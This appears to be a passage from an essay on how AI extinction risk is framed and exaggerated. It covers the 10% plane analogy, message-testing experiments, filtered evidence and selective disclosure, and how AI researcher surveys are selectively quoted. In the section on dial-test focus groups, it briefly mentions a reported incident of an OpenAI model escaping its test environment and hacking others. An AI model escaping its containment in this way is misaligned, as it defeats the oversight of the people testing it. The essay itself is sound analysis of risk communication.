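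But planes also have a failure rate known from many millions of flights, crash investigations, and tests of parts to breaking point. When an aircraft engineer says "one in ten", listeners assume the figure is based on records or tests. No such records exist for AI extinction. The Axios variant is better here, since nobody has flown the next generation of aircraft, but listeners will still assume that Boeing's head of safety is drawing on a century of crash data from similar planes.

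The difference affects how far a listener should trust the number. A passenger who learns of a measured failure rate of 10% should adopt that figure, but someone who hears one researcher's degree of belief should weigh it against what other informed people think. If three equally credible researchers say 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the simple average is 3.7%, and a listener who has heard only the first will believe 10%. Most people would also refuse to board at 3.7%, but they would believe the danger was lower.

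The plane comparison also makes refusal look like a small sacrifice. A passenger can usually take another flight, whereas giving up advanced AI would mean giving up whatever medicines and discoveries it might have produced. People who expect a great deal from AI would choose a different comparison, such as a patient with a fatal illness considering an operation that kills one patient in ten. The risk of death is the same as on the plane, but many patients would accept it.

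A speaker can convey the same stakes without the false precision: "Nobody has flown a plane like this. Its safety chief guesses that it has a one-in-ten chance of crashing, and some of her colleagues think she is far too worried. Would you board?" Most people would probably still say no, so the speaker can make the original comparison's practical point without the imported failure rate. Including that rate only makes the number seem more authoritative than it is.

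### Experiments with AI risk messages

Several groups have tested how messages about AI risk affect audiences. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In three preregistered studies in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, people read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in tone.

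The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. They found no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In one study, ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction, but the fall did not appear in the next study. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

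A handful of headlines can therefore shift beliefs slightly. The clearest effect was on beliefs about what AI is capable of, and believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is weaker than believing that it probably will. The capability question blurred this difference because participants judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might be mixing several things and asked about likelihood and impact separately in their later studies. A shift of a quarter of a point also doesn't show exaggeration by itself, since some participants may have been too relaxed to begin with.

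Wording seems to affect readers less than content does. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people several pages about either recommendation systems or the language models behind chatbots. Half the participants read versions with humanlike language, saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The others read the same content in drier terms, saying that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. Across both technologies, the results for twelve of thirteen measures favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the other was inconclusive.

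A further 97 participants read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 to 1 for a more negative view of AI's effect on society and about 37 to 1 for lower confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to an extinction warning, that humans might lose control of AI. The packet had no comparison group, so part of the change could come from answering questions twice. Still, the results suggest that frightening material can make people's general view of AI more negative without clearly changing what they believe about the specific danger.

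A longer argument may do more. At the Harvard event described earlier, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the two men co-wrote, the mean estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment among 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. This group's confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

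Soares and Kestin take the rising confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. That may be right, but newcomers who have just heard a forceful case for one conclusion would also feel surer if they had been misled. There was no control group, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The two experts who changed their minds are interesting because they already knew ways of framing the question other than Soares's, though two cases prove very little.

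Campaigners have run their own tests of which messages work best. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of eighteen and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers argue that reminders of death make people defensive and that an AI takeover is too remote from ordinary life. Their stated aim is to mobilise the public, and they ranked the messages' appeal without measuring what people believed before or afterwards.

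Their advice shows that a speaker can exaggerate without mentioning extinction. They recommend stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They explain that vivid cases come to mind easily, so such outcomes may seem more common than they are, and they consider the stories useful "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that relies on this effect leaves its audience overestimating how often these harms happen, even if every story is true.

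More recent tests favour combining current problems with future risks. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the consultancy held in July and August, in which participants turned a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions as they listened. Conservative and liberal men and women responded well to a story that starts with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophes. This order is easy to follow, but it also lets the credibility of what has already happened carry over to predictions.

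### Backtracking, and the objection that no frame is neutral

Every speaker has to frame the facts, but that doesn't mean framing can't be a fault. Anyone who describes the disease programmes must mention lives saved, deaths or both. Even a bare percentage turned out to be a frame. Someone who talks only about chatbots and jobs has framed AI as much as someone who talks only about extinction.

Speakers can't avoid framing the facts they present, but some frames are more misleading than others. A speaker can be at fault for using a frame that keeps audiences from considering the facts in another way.

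McKaughan and Elliott (2013), in *Backtracking and the Ethics of Framing*, turn this into a usable test. They accept that communicators need frames, but ask that the audience be able to "backtrack" from the frame to relatively uncontroversial facts and see how the frame relates to their own values. In earlier work, which they mention in a note, Elliott based this on self-determination, the idea that people who receive scientific information should be able to make up their own minds about it. McKaughan and Elliott suggest that speakers can help by pointing out the frame's weaknesses, heading off likely misunderstandings, separating well-supported findings from speculation, and acknowledging the main alternative frames.

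The bare question "Would you board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing?" fails this test because a listener cannot tell from it that the 10% is somebody's judgement, that there are no crash records, or that colleagues disagree. The rewritten question is much better. "Nobody has flown a plane like this" shows the weakness of the comparison, "guesses" prevents the main misunderstanding, and the mention of colleagues shows that the figure is disputed. To offer an alternative frame as well, the speaker would have to mention something like the dying patient and the operation, and let the audience decide which case is more like their own.

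The three-part story from the dial tests has the advantage of starting with an incident that listeners can look up, the model's escape. But if the speaker tells all three parts in the same confident voice, the audience may hear the future catastrophe as the next item in a series. One sentence before the catastrophe would fix most of this: "Everything I've described so far has already happened; the next part hasn't, and experts disagree about how likely it is." The speaker should also explain that the incident is evidence that a model can get out of a test environment, but much weaker evidence that a model could defeat every human attempt to stop it.

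Some evidence suggests that alternative frames help. In a 2004 study of attitudes to a hate group's rally, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found that people who were given both the free-speech and the public-safety arguments tended to fall back on their own principles instead of following either frame. But most people who see a warning on social media will not open the link to the caveats, so the chance to backtrack won't help them. A message that careful readers can correct may still leave many others with the wrong belief. For a mass audience, the correction therefore has to be short enough to fit in the message itself, as it does in the rewritten plane question. That question is the kind of metaphor Schneider asked for, one that conveys both urgency and uncertainty.

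In a later paper on environmental health, summarised in SciComm Bites' *The frame game*, Elliott and three colleagues recommend avoiding some frames altogether, because disclosing their problems doesn't repair them. For example, when researchers described the effect of the herbicide atrazine on frogs as "chemical castration", the phrase spread widely, and some groups used it for misogynistic and homophobic commentary. "Everyone dies" may be a similar case, because people can easily remember it and forget the "if" in front of it.

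Backtracking also works only if there are solid facts behind the frame. A listener who works back from the plane comparison reaches a researcher's 10% estimate, a judgement that might have been different if the question had been asked in another format. The firmest facts available are that certain people hold certain beliefs for certain reasons, which is useful to know but much less informative than a crash record. Even where solid facts exist, the speaker has usually chosen which ones to present, so an audience can recognise the frame, check every statement, find them all true, and still have a poor sample of the evidence.

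## How a one-sided selection of true evidence shifts belief

An unrepresentative selection of true evidence exaggerates a danger when it leads the audience to believe the danger is greater than the full evidence supports. For example, if a warning leaves readers thinking the chance of extinction is 30% when the full evidence supports 5%, it has exaggerated the risk by 25 percentage points.

A message exaggerates when it helps raise its audience's estimate of the risk to a level above what the full evidence supports, so the same article can exaggerate for one audience and inform another, depending on where each started. Suppose again that the full evidence supports 5%. A frightening article that moves readers from 0.1% to 3% brings them closer to the evidence, even if it is one-sided. Readers who go from 40% to 30% still overestimate the danger, but not because of the article.

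### Why the choice of items is evidence too

Filtered evidence is true evidence that reaches an audience only after someone has chosen which items to pass on. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks how a careful listener should treat it. He imagines a "clever arguer" selling a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may not lie, but he may leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. A listener who ignores the stamp throws away evidence. But if the listener raises his estimate that the box holds a diamond at every such sign, and there are enough signs to choose from, the arguer can make him believe anything.

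The solution is to remember that the listener has learned two things: that the box has a blue stamp, and that this speaker chose to mention it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both possibilities equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports only that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. Three possible rules give these answers:

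| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Would pick three heads at random whenever there were at least three | 59% |
| Would report every head | 6% |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker picked the three flips in advance, three heads make the odds 8 to 1, or 89%. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven of the ten flips must have been tails, and the odds fall to 1 to 16. If the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three, the report is weak evidence, because that happens 99.7% of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70% of the time with one that favours tails. A listener who ignores how the speaker chose what to report will be 89% confident that the coin favours heads in all three cases.

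A campaigner's list of three alarming incidents is often like the middle row. If laboratories run thousands of safety tests on AI systems, they will probably find three alarming results whether or not the technology is on course to kill everyone. The details of the incidents may still matter, but the fact that three exist proves little.

In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky described how a listener's belief should change as a one-sided speaker talks. It should rise with each point, because the listener learns that the speaker had at least that much to say. It should drop sharply when the speaker stops and draws a conclusion, because the listener learns that there was nothing more. Three alarming incidents from a campaigner should therefore persuade people less if the campaigner has run out of material than if the host has cut them off.

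Suspicion of filtering can also become an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument, which Yudkowsky warns against. People who know a debate well already know the best arguments for their own side. They have no reason to imagine that the speaker is hiding more evidence in their favour, so they have to deal with the facts presented. Suspicion makes more sense for people hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side, as many readers of Coxon's resignation post were.

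### Three experts out of ten

Suppose ten experts give the following probabilities of extinction from AI: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 18%. A speaker reports only the three highest answers, which have a mean of 53%.

A listener who takes these three experts as typical will believe that experts put the risk at 53% on average. Many people reason this way. In the experiments on missing information in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants corrected fully for what they had not seen, but many gave exactly the answer they would have reached by ignoring it. In the published version, Enke describes them as using the mean of their sample as the mean of the whole population.

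A listener who knows that these are the three highest answers out of ten can estimate the group's views much more accurately, because she knows that none of the other seven experts said more than 20%. If all seven said 0%, the overall mean is 160 ÷ 10 = 16%. If all seven said 20%, it is (160 + 140) ÷ 10 = 30%. The mean must therefore be between 16% and 30%, and the median can't be above 20%.

The listener needs to know both that the speaker picked the three highest answers and how many experts answered. Without the number of experts, she can work out very little. If only three answered, the mean is 53%. If a thousand did, it could be anywhere from 0.16% to about 20%.

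The same true numbers therefore mislead one listener by 35 percentage points and the other not at all. The harm depends on whether the audience knows how the speaker chose the numbers and how many there were to choose from. A speaker can supply both facts by saying, "These are the three highest of the ten answers."

This disclosure helps less when the speaker reports the three lowest answers. These are 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, and a trusting listener will conclude that experts put the risk at about 0.5%. A listener who knows the rule avoids that mistake, but she learns only that the other seven said at least 1%, so the mean could be anywhere between 0.9% and 70%.

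### What a sceptical listener needs to know

Speakers seldom say how they chose their evidence, but listeners can sometimes work it out from the speakers' motives. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misreport them. In the simplest version, the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something and assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters.

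The proof compares the buyer's opinion of the product after the salesman's report with the opinion he would have if he knew everything. The salesman will never choose a report that makes the product look worse than the whole truth would, so the buyer's opinion is never too low. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy can't be too optimistic on average. With no underestimates to offset overestimates, his opinion can never be too high either, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding information.

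Public warnings are closer to another version, in which the buyer can take in only a few of many facts. Milgrom showed that if the salesman reports the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one he heard, neither can gain by behaving differently. The buyer doesn't learn everything, but his assumption keeps the salesman from systematically fooling him. The same reasoning put the experts' mean between 16% and 30%.

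These results assume that the speaker can't lie and that the listener knows how many facts exist, knows which way the speaker wants to push, and draws the right conclusion. Readers of an extinction warning rarely know how many experts the writer could have quoted, and they may not know whether the writer is a campaigner or a neutral reporter. If they guess wrong, their scepticism creates another error. Suppose an honest speaker picks 5, 5 and 10% as the most representative of the ten answers. A listener who assumes that these are the top three will put the mean between 2% and 5.5%, far below the true 18%. Speakers who select their evidence unfairly make honest ones harder to believe.

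*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested Milgrom's theory in the laboratory. Senders knew the true value of something and saw a pool of up to fifty clues about it. They could show a receiver at most one clue in some versions and three in others. Receivers tried to guess the true value, while senders wanted the guess to be as high as possible. Most senders showed the most favourable clues they had. Receivers trusted the clues less when the pool was larger, so they understood that senders were selecting. But they still guessed too high in every version, even though the researchers had told everyone the size of the pool. People outside the laboratory will probably do worse, because they usually don't know how large the pool is.

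When they knew that the true value was low, a minority of senders refused to show high clues that would suggest otherwise, even though the rules allowed it and refusing left them worse off. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse", but doubt that mandatory disclosure solves the problem. A sender who has fifty clues and must show three will show the three most favorable. Similarly, a newspaper required to quote three experts on extinction could still quote the three most alarming.

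People also infer too little from missing information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and that many receivers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. In an early draft, the researchers reported that receivers drew better conclusions when they learned how often senders at each level of quality disclosed it. The public can't get that kind of feedback on extinction forecasts, because nobody will know for decades which were too high.

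### Whether rival advocates correct the error

If one biased speaker misleads people, a speaker with the opposite bias might correct the false impression. Courts rely on this idea. Yudkowsky explains that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and that between them the prosecution and the defence have a motive to present every piece of evidence.

In the ten-expert example, a critic might answer the campaigner's 20, 50 and 90% with 0.1, 0.5 and 1%. A listener who averages all six numbers gets 27%. That is much closer to the true mean of 18% than the 53% she would get from the campaigner's three alone, though still far from the median of 5%. If she knows that the six are the top three and bottom three of ten, she can place the mean between 17% and 24%. But neither advocate has any reason to mention the two experts who said 5%, so the debate gives her the impression of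 two opposed groups, when four of the ten experts are in between.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined when competition between interested speakers brings out the facts. If the listener reasons strategically and knows enough about the subject and the speakers' aims, competition may be unnecessary, because even a single interested party will reveal what matters. If the listener lacks either, competition is generally not enough, but it can make up for the lack when the rivals' interests are so opposed that one wants to publish the facts the other wants to hide. In other cases, listeners need both competing speakers and a good deal of scepticism.

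The debate about human extinction from AI only partly meets these conditions. AI companies warn about the danger and also sell the technology. Many campaigners who want to regulate those companies think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Evidence that helps none of these groups may never reach the public, even if an undecided person would want to know it.

Attacking an opponent's omissions can also lead to worse decisions. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, analyses a court in which two opposed parties choose what evidence to disclose, and each can then try to persuade the court that the other has withheld something. Without proper safeguards, these challenges make the court's decisions worse. Accusations that doomsayers or AI companies are hiding evidence therefore don't necessarily leave the public better informed.

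### A simulation of selective sharing

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates listeners who don't correct for selection. The model is based on the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet emphasising research favourable to smoking. The method the industry used to play down a danger could also be used to play one up.

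The simulated scientists choose between two treatments, A and B. A works half the time. B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse than A. In each round, those who favour B try it several times, share their results with colleagues, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policy makers start out doubting B and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist reads every result and, without falsifying any, passes on to the policy makers only those that make B look worse than A.

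If B works 55% of the time and each scientist tries it ten times, about 26% of the experiments will show fewer than five successes by chance. With 20 scientists testing B, the propagandist will have about five misleading results to pass on in every round.

Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings and looked at the runs in which the scientists became more than 99% confident in the right answer. In these runs, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists' when there was no propagandist. With a propagandist, the policy makers became nearly certain of the wrong answer in many of the settings.

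The researchers describe the process as a tug of war. If *B*ₜ is a policy maker's confidence in treatment B in round *t*, then on average

*B*ₜ₊₁ = *Y*ₚ × *Y*ₛ × *B*ₜ

where *Y*ₛ, the effect of hearing from scientists, is always greater than 1, and *Y*ₚ, the effect of hearing from the propagandist, is always less than 1. If their product is below 1, confidence in the truth shrinks with each round, and a long scientific debate only gives the propagandist more time.

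Small studies help the propagandist because they more often point the wrong way. With 1,000 trials per experiment instead of ten, fewer than one experiment in a thousand would do so. It also helps the propagandist if the treatments are nearly equal or if policy makers listen to few scientists. Adding scientists while each policy maker still listened to the same number often helped the propagandist too, because a larger community produced more misleading results to share.

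The researchers also replaced the propagandist with a "fair" journalist, who reported one result for each side in every round and was the policy makers' only source. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything or picked two results at random. Balanced reporting never did better than these alternatives, because it hid how many more results favoured B.

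The policy makers in this model are naive. They treat each result as if nobody had selected it, and they may count the same result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist without changing the overall pattern, but Milgrom's sceptical buyer would be much harder to fool. The scientists in the model can also settle their question by repeating an experiment, which nobody can do with extinction. The model is still useful for showing that selective sharing works best when each finding is weak, findings point both ways, and the debate drags on. The evidence about AI extinction is like that, so both campaigners and their critics have a great deal to choose from.

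### True but misleading stories about vaccines

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured something similar on Facebook, looking at stories that made people reluctant to take a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false or misleading with unflagged stories that still encouraged doubts about the vaccine, many of them accurate reports in mainstream newspapers.

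The researchers first showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links popular on Facebook in the first three months of the vaccine's rollout, and combined each prediction with the number of people who saw the link (MIT Sloan, *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook*, 2024). *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) reports that the experiments had 18,725 participants and the estimates covered about 233 million American users.

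Flagged falsehoods reduced each viewer's intention to get vaccinated more than unflagged stories did, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Overall, the unflagged stories therefore reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much as the flagged posts. The most viewed unflagged story, with 54.9 million views, was a newspaper report about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. The article described the cause of death as uncertain, but the headline suggested that the vaccine was responsible, and most people on social media never read past the headline.

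Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen as saying that the unflagged stories may have lowered users' intention to get vaccinated by 2.3 percentage points, equivalent to roughly three million people who might otherwise have had the vaccine. This is a rough estimate because the researchers measured intentions, not vaccinations, and predicted the effect of most links without testing it. The 46-fold difference depends on the same predictions, but also on the huge difference in views, which Facebook counted directly.

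The doctor's story misled readers because it reported one death but not the number of people who had taken the vaccine safely. Allen gives another example from the weeks before the 2020 American election, when the most popular story on Facebook reported that someone had found military ballots in the rubbish, most of them for Donald Trump. That was true, but there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. In both cases readers didn't know the total, just like a listener who hears three extinction estimates but doesn't know how many experts there were.

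### When people disagree about the full evidence

Health agencies had safety records for millions of vaccinated people, so researchers know roughly what a well-informed reader should have believed and can call the vaccine headlines misleading with some confidence. But nobody can say what a well-informed reader should believe about the risk that AI causes human extinction without taking a side in the debate. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's long tournament didn't settle that debate.

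This disagreement among experts is a serious problem for anyone who defines exaggeration as a gap between two beliefs, because the size of the gap depends on who measures it. The expert who said 90% will think an audience at 53% is still too calm, while the one who said 0.1% will think even the overall mean of 18% is greatly exaggerated. Scholars of threat inflation try to avoid this problem by asking what a disinterested analyst would conclude, but such an analyst may only be able to offer a range of reasonable answers.

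The gap is much easier to measure when the belief is about expert opinion. An audience that thinks experts put the risk at 53% on average is wrong about the experts, whatever the actual risk from AI. A speaker who believes the risk is 90% can say so and give her reasons. But if she supports her view by quoting only the three highest estimates to people who don't know about the other seven, she exaggerates how much the experts agree with her, even if she is right about the risk.

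## Quoting only the highest estimates

Real estimates are at least as far apart as those of the ten imaginary experts in that example. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Anyone who wants an alarming or reassuring number can therefore find a qualified person who believes it. Quoting a survey limits this choice because a whole group answers, but the person quoting it still chooses which group and which question to mention.

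### What different groups have answered

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, contacting people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports its 2022 and 2023 results together. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced separate figures for experts and superforecasters. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled attendees before the event, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

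| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Number of answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Some of the tournament's 169 participants | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Some of the same 169 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 149 | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | The same, through human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% |
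| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 59 | 25% |

The highest median is about 66 times the lowest. Some of that gap exists because the tournament's participants forecast only extinction, while the other groups' questions also covered disempowerment. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The means are higher than the medians, at 14% to 21% for the researchers, depending on the question, and 34% for the safety leaders.

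The 59 safety leaders also disagreed among themselves, with answers from 5% to 95%. The lowest answer was the same as the median answer from AI researchers in 2023.

The researchers' figures date from 2023, and AI has changed so much since then that nobody should present them as what researchers think today. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but the results were still missing in March 2026, when the creator of *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a Manifold bet on them, decided to extend its deadline.

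### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023, one statistic from the 2022 survey spread much further than the rest. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told an audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans "go extinct from our inability to control AI" (quoted in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*).

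The number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). That summer, the organisation contacted about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some partial, a response rate of 17%. Harris's sentence matches a question about the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from the 162 people who responded to it was 10%, so at least 81 of them said 10% or more.

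Harris presented those 162 people as "AI researchers" and left out disempowerment. The physicist Max Tegmark went further in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), writing that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, without mentioning loss of control. He asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers said the same of an approaching asteroid. Like the plane comparison, this makes a guess sound like a measurement, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit.

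Harari, Harris and Raskin were more careful in the *New York Times* essay that compared AI to a plane. As Stuff (2023) quotes them, they wrote "half of those surveyed" and kept the bracketed words about disempowerment. But they referred to a survey of over 700 academics, although only 162 had answered the question about losing control.

Dropping the loss of control matters because the 149 people asked about disaster from AI in general gave a median of only 5%. To be consistent, anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster through loss of control must think there is at least a 10% chance of disaster from AI in general. AI Impacts suggests that the discrepancy came from either noise or the representativeness heuristic, the habit of finding a detailed story more likely than the broader claim that includes it. Noise is now a poor explanation, because much larger groups answered the same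 two questions in the 2023 survey and the medians were the same. The campaigners had quoted the question whose wording draws higher answers, but we can't tell from this which median is closer to what researchers really think.

Their word "half" is fairly accurate. All participants in 2022 were also asked to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 48% of those who answered gave the worst outcome at least 10%. A quarter gave it 0%, a figure missing from all the famous versions.

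The word "extinction" is a bigger problem. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, and says that reducing the results to a "risk of extinction" can mislead. People who hear Tegmark's sentence will think of everyone dying, though some respondents may have had in mind a future where people survive under the permanent control of machines.

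People still cite the 2022 figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with the 48% figure. It keeps the original wording and gives the year, so it is more accurate than most versions. But when AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023 and received almost five times as many answers, the share was 38%.

### The critics' 4%

The claim also attracted a misleading rebuttal. In May 2023, the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin published an article titled *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. His main evidence was that the question had "a response rate of four percent", which he got by dividing the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted (3.8%).

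AI Impacts put the question only to a random subset of participants and gave others the more general version. A reader who doesn't know this will assume that the 96% of researchers who gave no answer saw the question and declined, or at least had the chance to answer. If a pollster asks each of 700 households one of four questions, each question gets about 175 answers even though nobody has refused. AI Impacts reports that in 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw any given question answered it.

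Random assignment leaves a smaller sample, which makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. With 162 answers, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The small sample was a fair reason for caution in 2023, but the next survey removed it. Of the 661 people who got the same question that autumn, 51% gave at least 10%.

Sundin's 4% is therefore a half-truth as defined earlier, because his readers needed to know about the random assignment to understand it. He may well have misunderstood the survey, and Grace admits that her organisation's 2022 write-up was terse. He should have used 17%, which is low enough to support his point that the people who replied might differ from those who didn't. He was also right that campaigners had picked the question with the higher median.

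To show how easily the same survey could be used to support the other side, he wrote some headlines of his own. In one, he wrote that twice as many AI researchers believe in a good outcome as in a bad one. He was comparing the 110 people who gave an extremely good outcome a probability of at least 50% with the 50 who did so for an extremely bad one. The other 399 people who answered that question gave neither outcome a probability that high, so the headline describes fewer than a third of those who answered.

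### Five true sentences from one survey

The 2023 survey offers even more choice. AI Impacts wrote to authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 researchers took part. The version that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in a journal in October 2025, under the same title as the preprint, breaks the answers down by question. All five of these sentences are accurate:

| Sentence | What a reader would probably believe |
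|---|---|
| "Just over half of the AI researchers who were asked see at least a 10% chance that we will fail to control AI, with extinction or similar disempowerment as the result." | Most of the field expects that we could well lose control, and is frightened. |
| "On average, the researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 16%." | A typical researcher thinks we are playing Russian roulette. |
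| "The median researcher put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%." | A typical researcher thinks disaster is unlikely, but far too likely to ignore. |
| "Most of the researchers, 62%, gave an extremely bad outcome such as extinction less than a 10% chance." | Most researchers aren't very worried. |
| "Two-thirds of the researchers think good outcomes from superhuman AI are more likely than bad ones." | The field is optimistic, and talk of extinction comes from a fringe. |

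The first and fourth sentences seem to contradict each other, though both describe the same survey. The first reports answers to the question about losing control, which were the highest, while the fourth reports answers to the question about five possible outcomes. People probably assign a lower probability to the worst outcome when they also have to assign probabilities to four others, and its mean was only 9%.

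The last sentence is the most misleading, because researchers can be optimistic on balance and still seriously worried. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Sorting researchers into optimists and pessimists hides the people who hold both views.

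The second and third sentences give the mean and the median, and neither alone shows how widely the answers varied. A better sentence would be "The middle answer was 5%, but nearly half of the researchers said 10% or more." It is shorter than the first and fourth sentences in the table and gives readers a rough idea of the centre and the spread. The speaker would still have to say that the outcome included disempowerment.

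Some journalists misreported the survey instead of just quoting it selectively. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* said that, according to the survey, there is a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The article presented the median of widely varying opinions as a finding about the world. It also attached the 5% to the wrong question, since the median for losing control was 10%. It then understated the optimists' estimates, saying that about half of them gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, when that half had given it at least 5%.

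Comparisons over time can also be quoted selectively. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, so a lobbyist could say that their fears had dropped by a third in a year. But the median stayed at 5%, and answers to the two direct questions about extinction and disempowerment hardly changed. A campaigner could just as truthfully say that researchers were no less worried after a year that included the arrival of ChatGPT.

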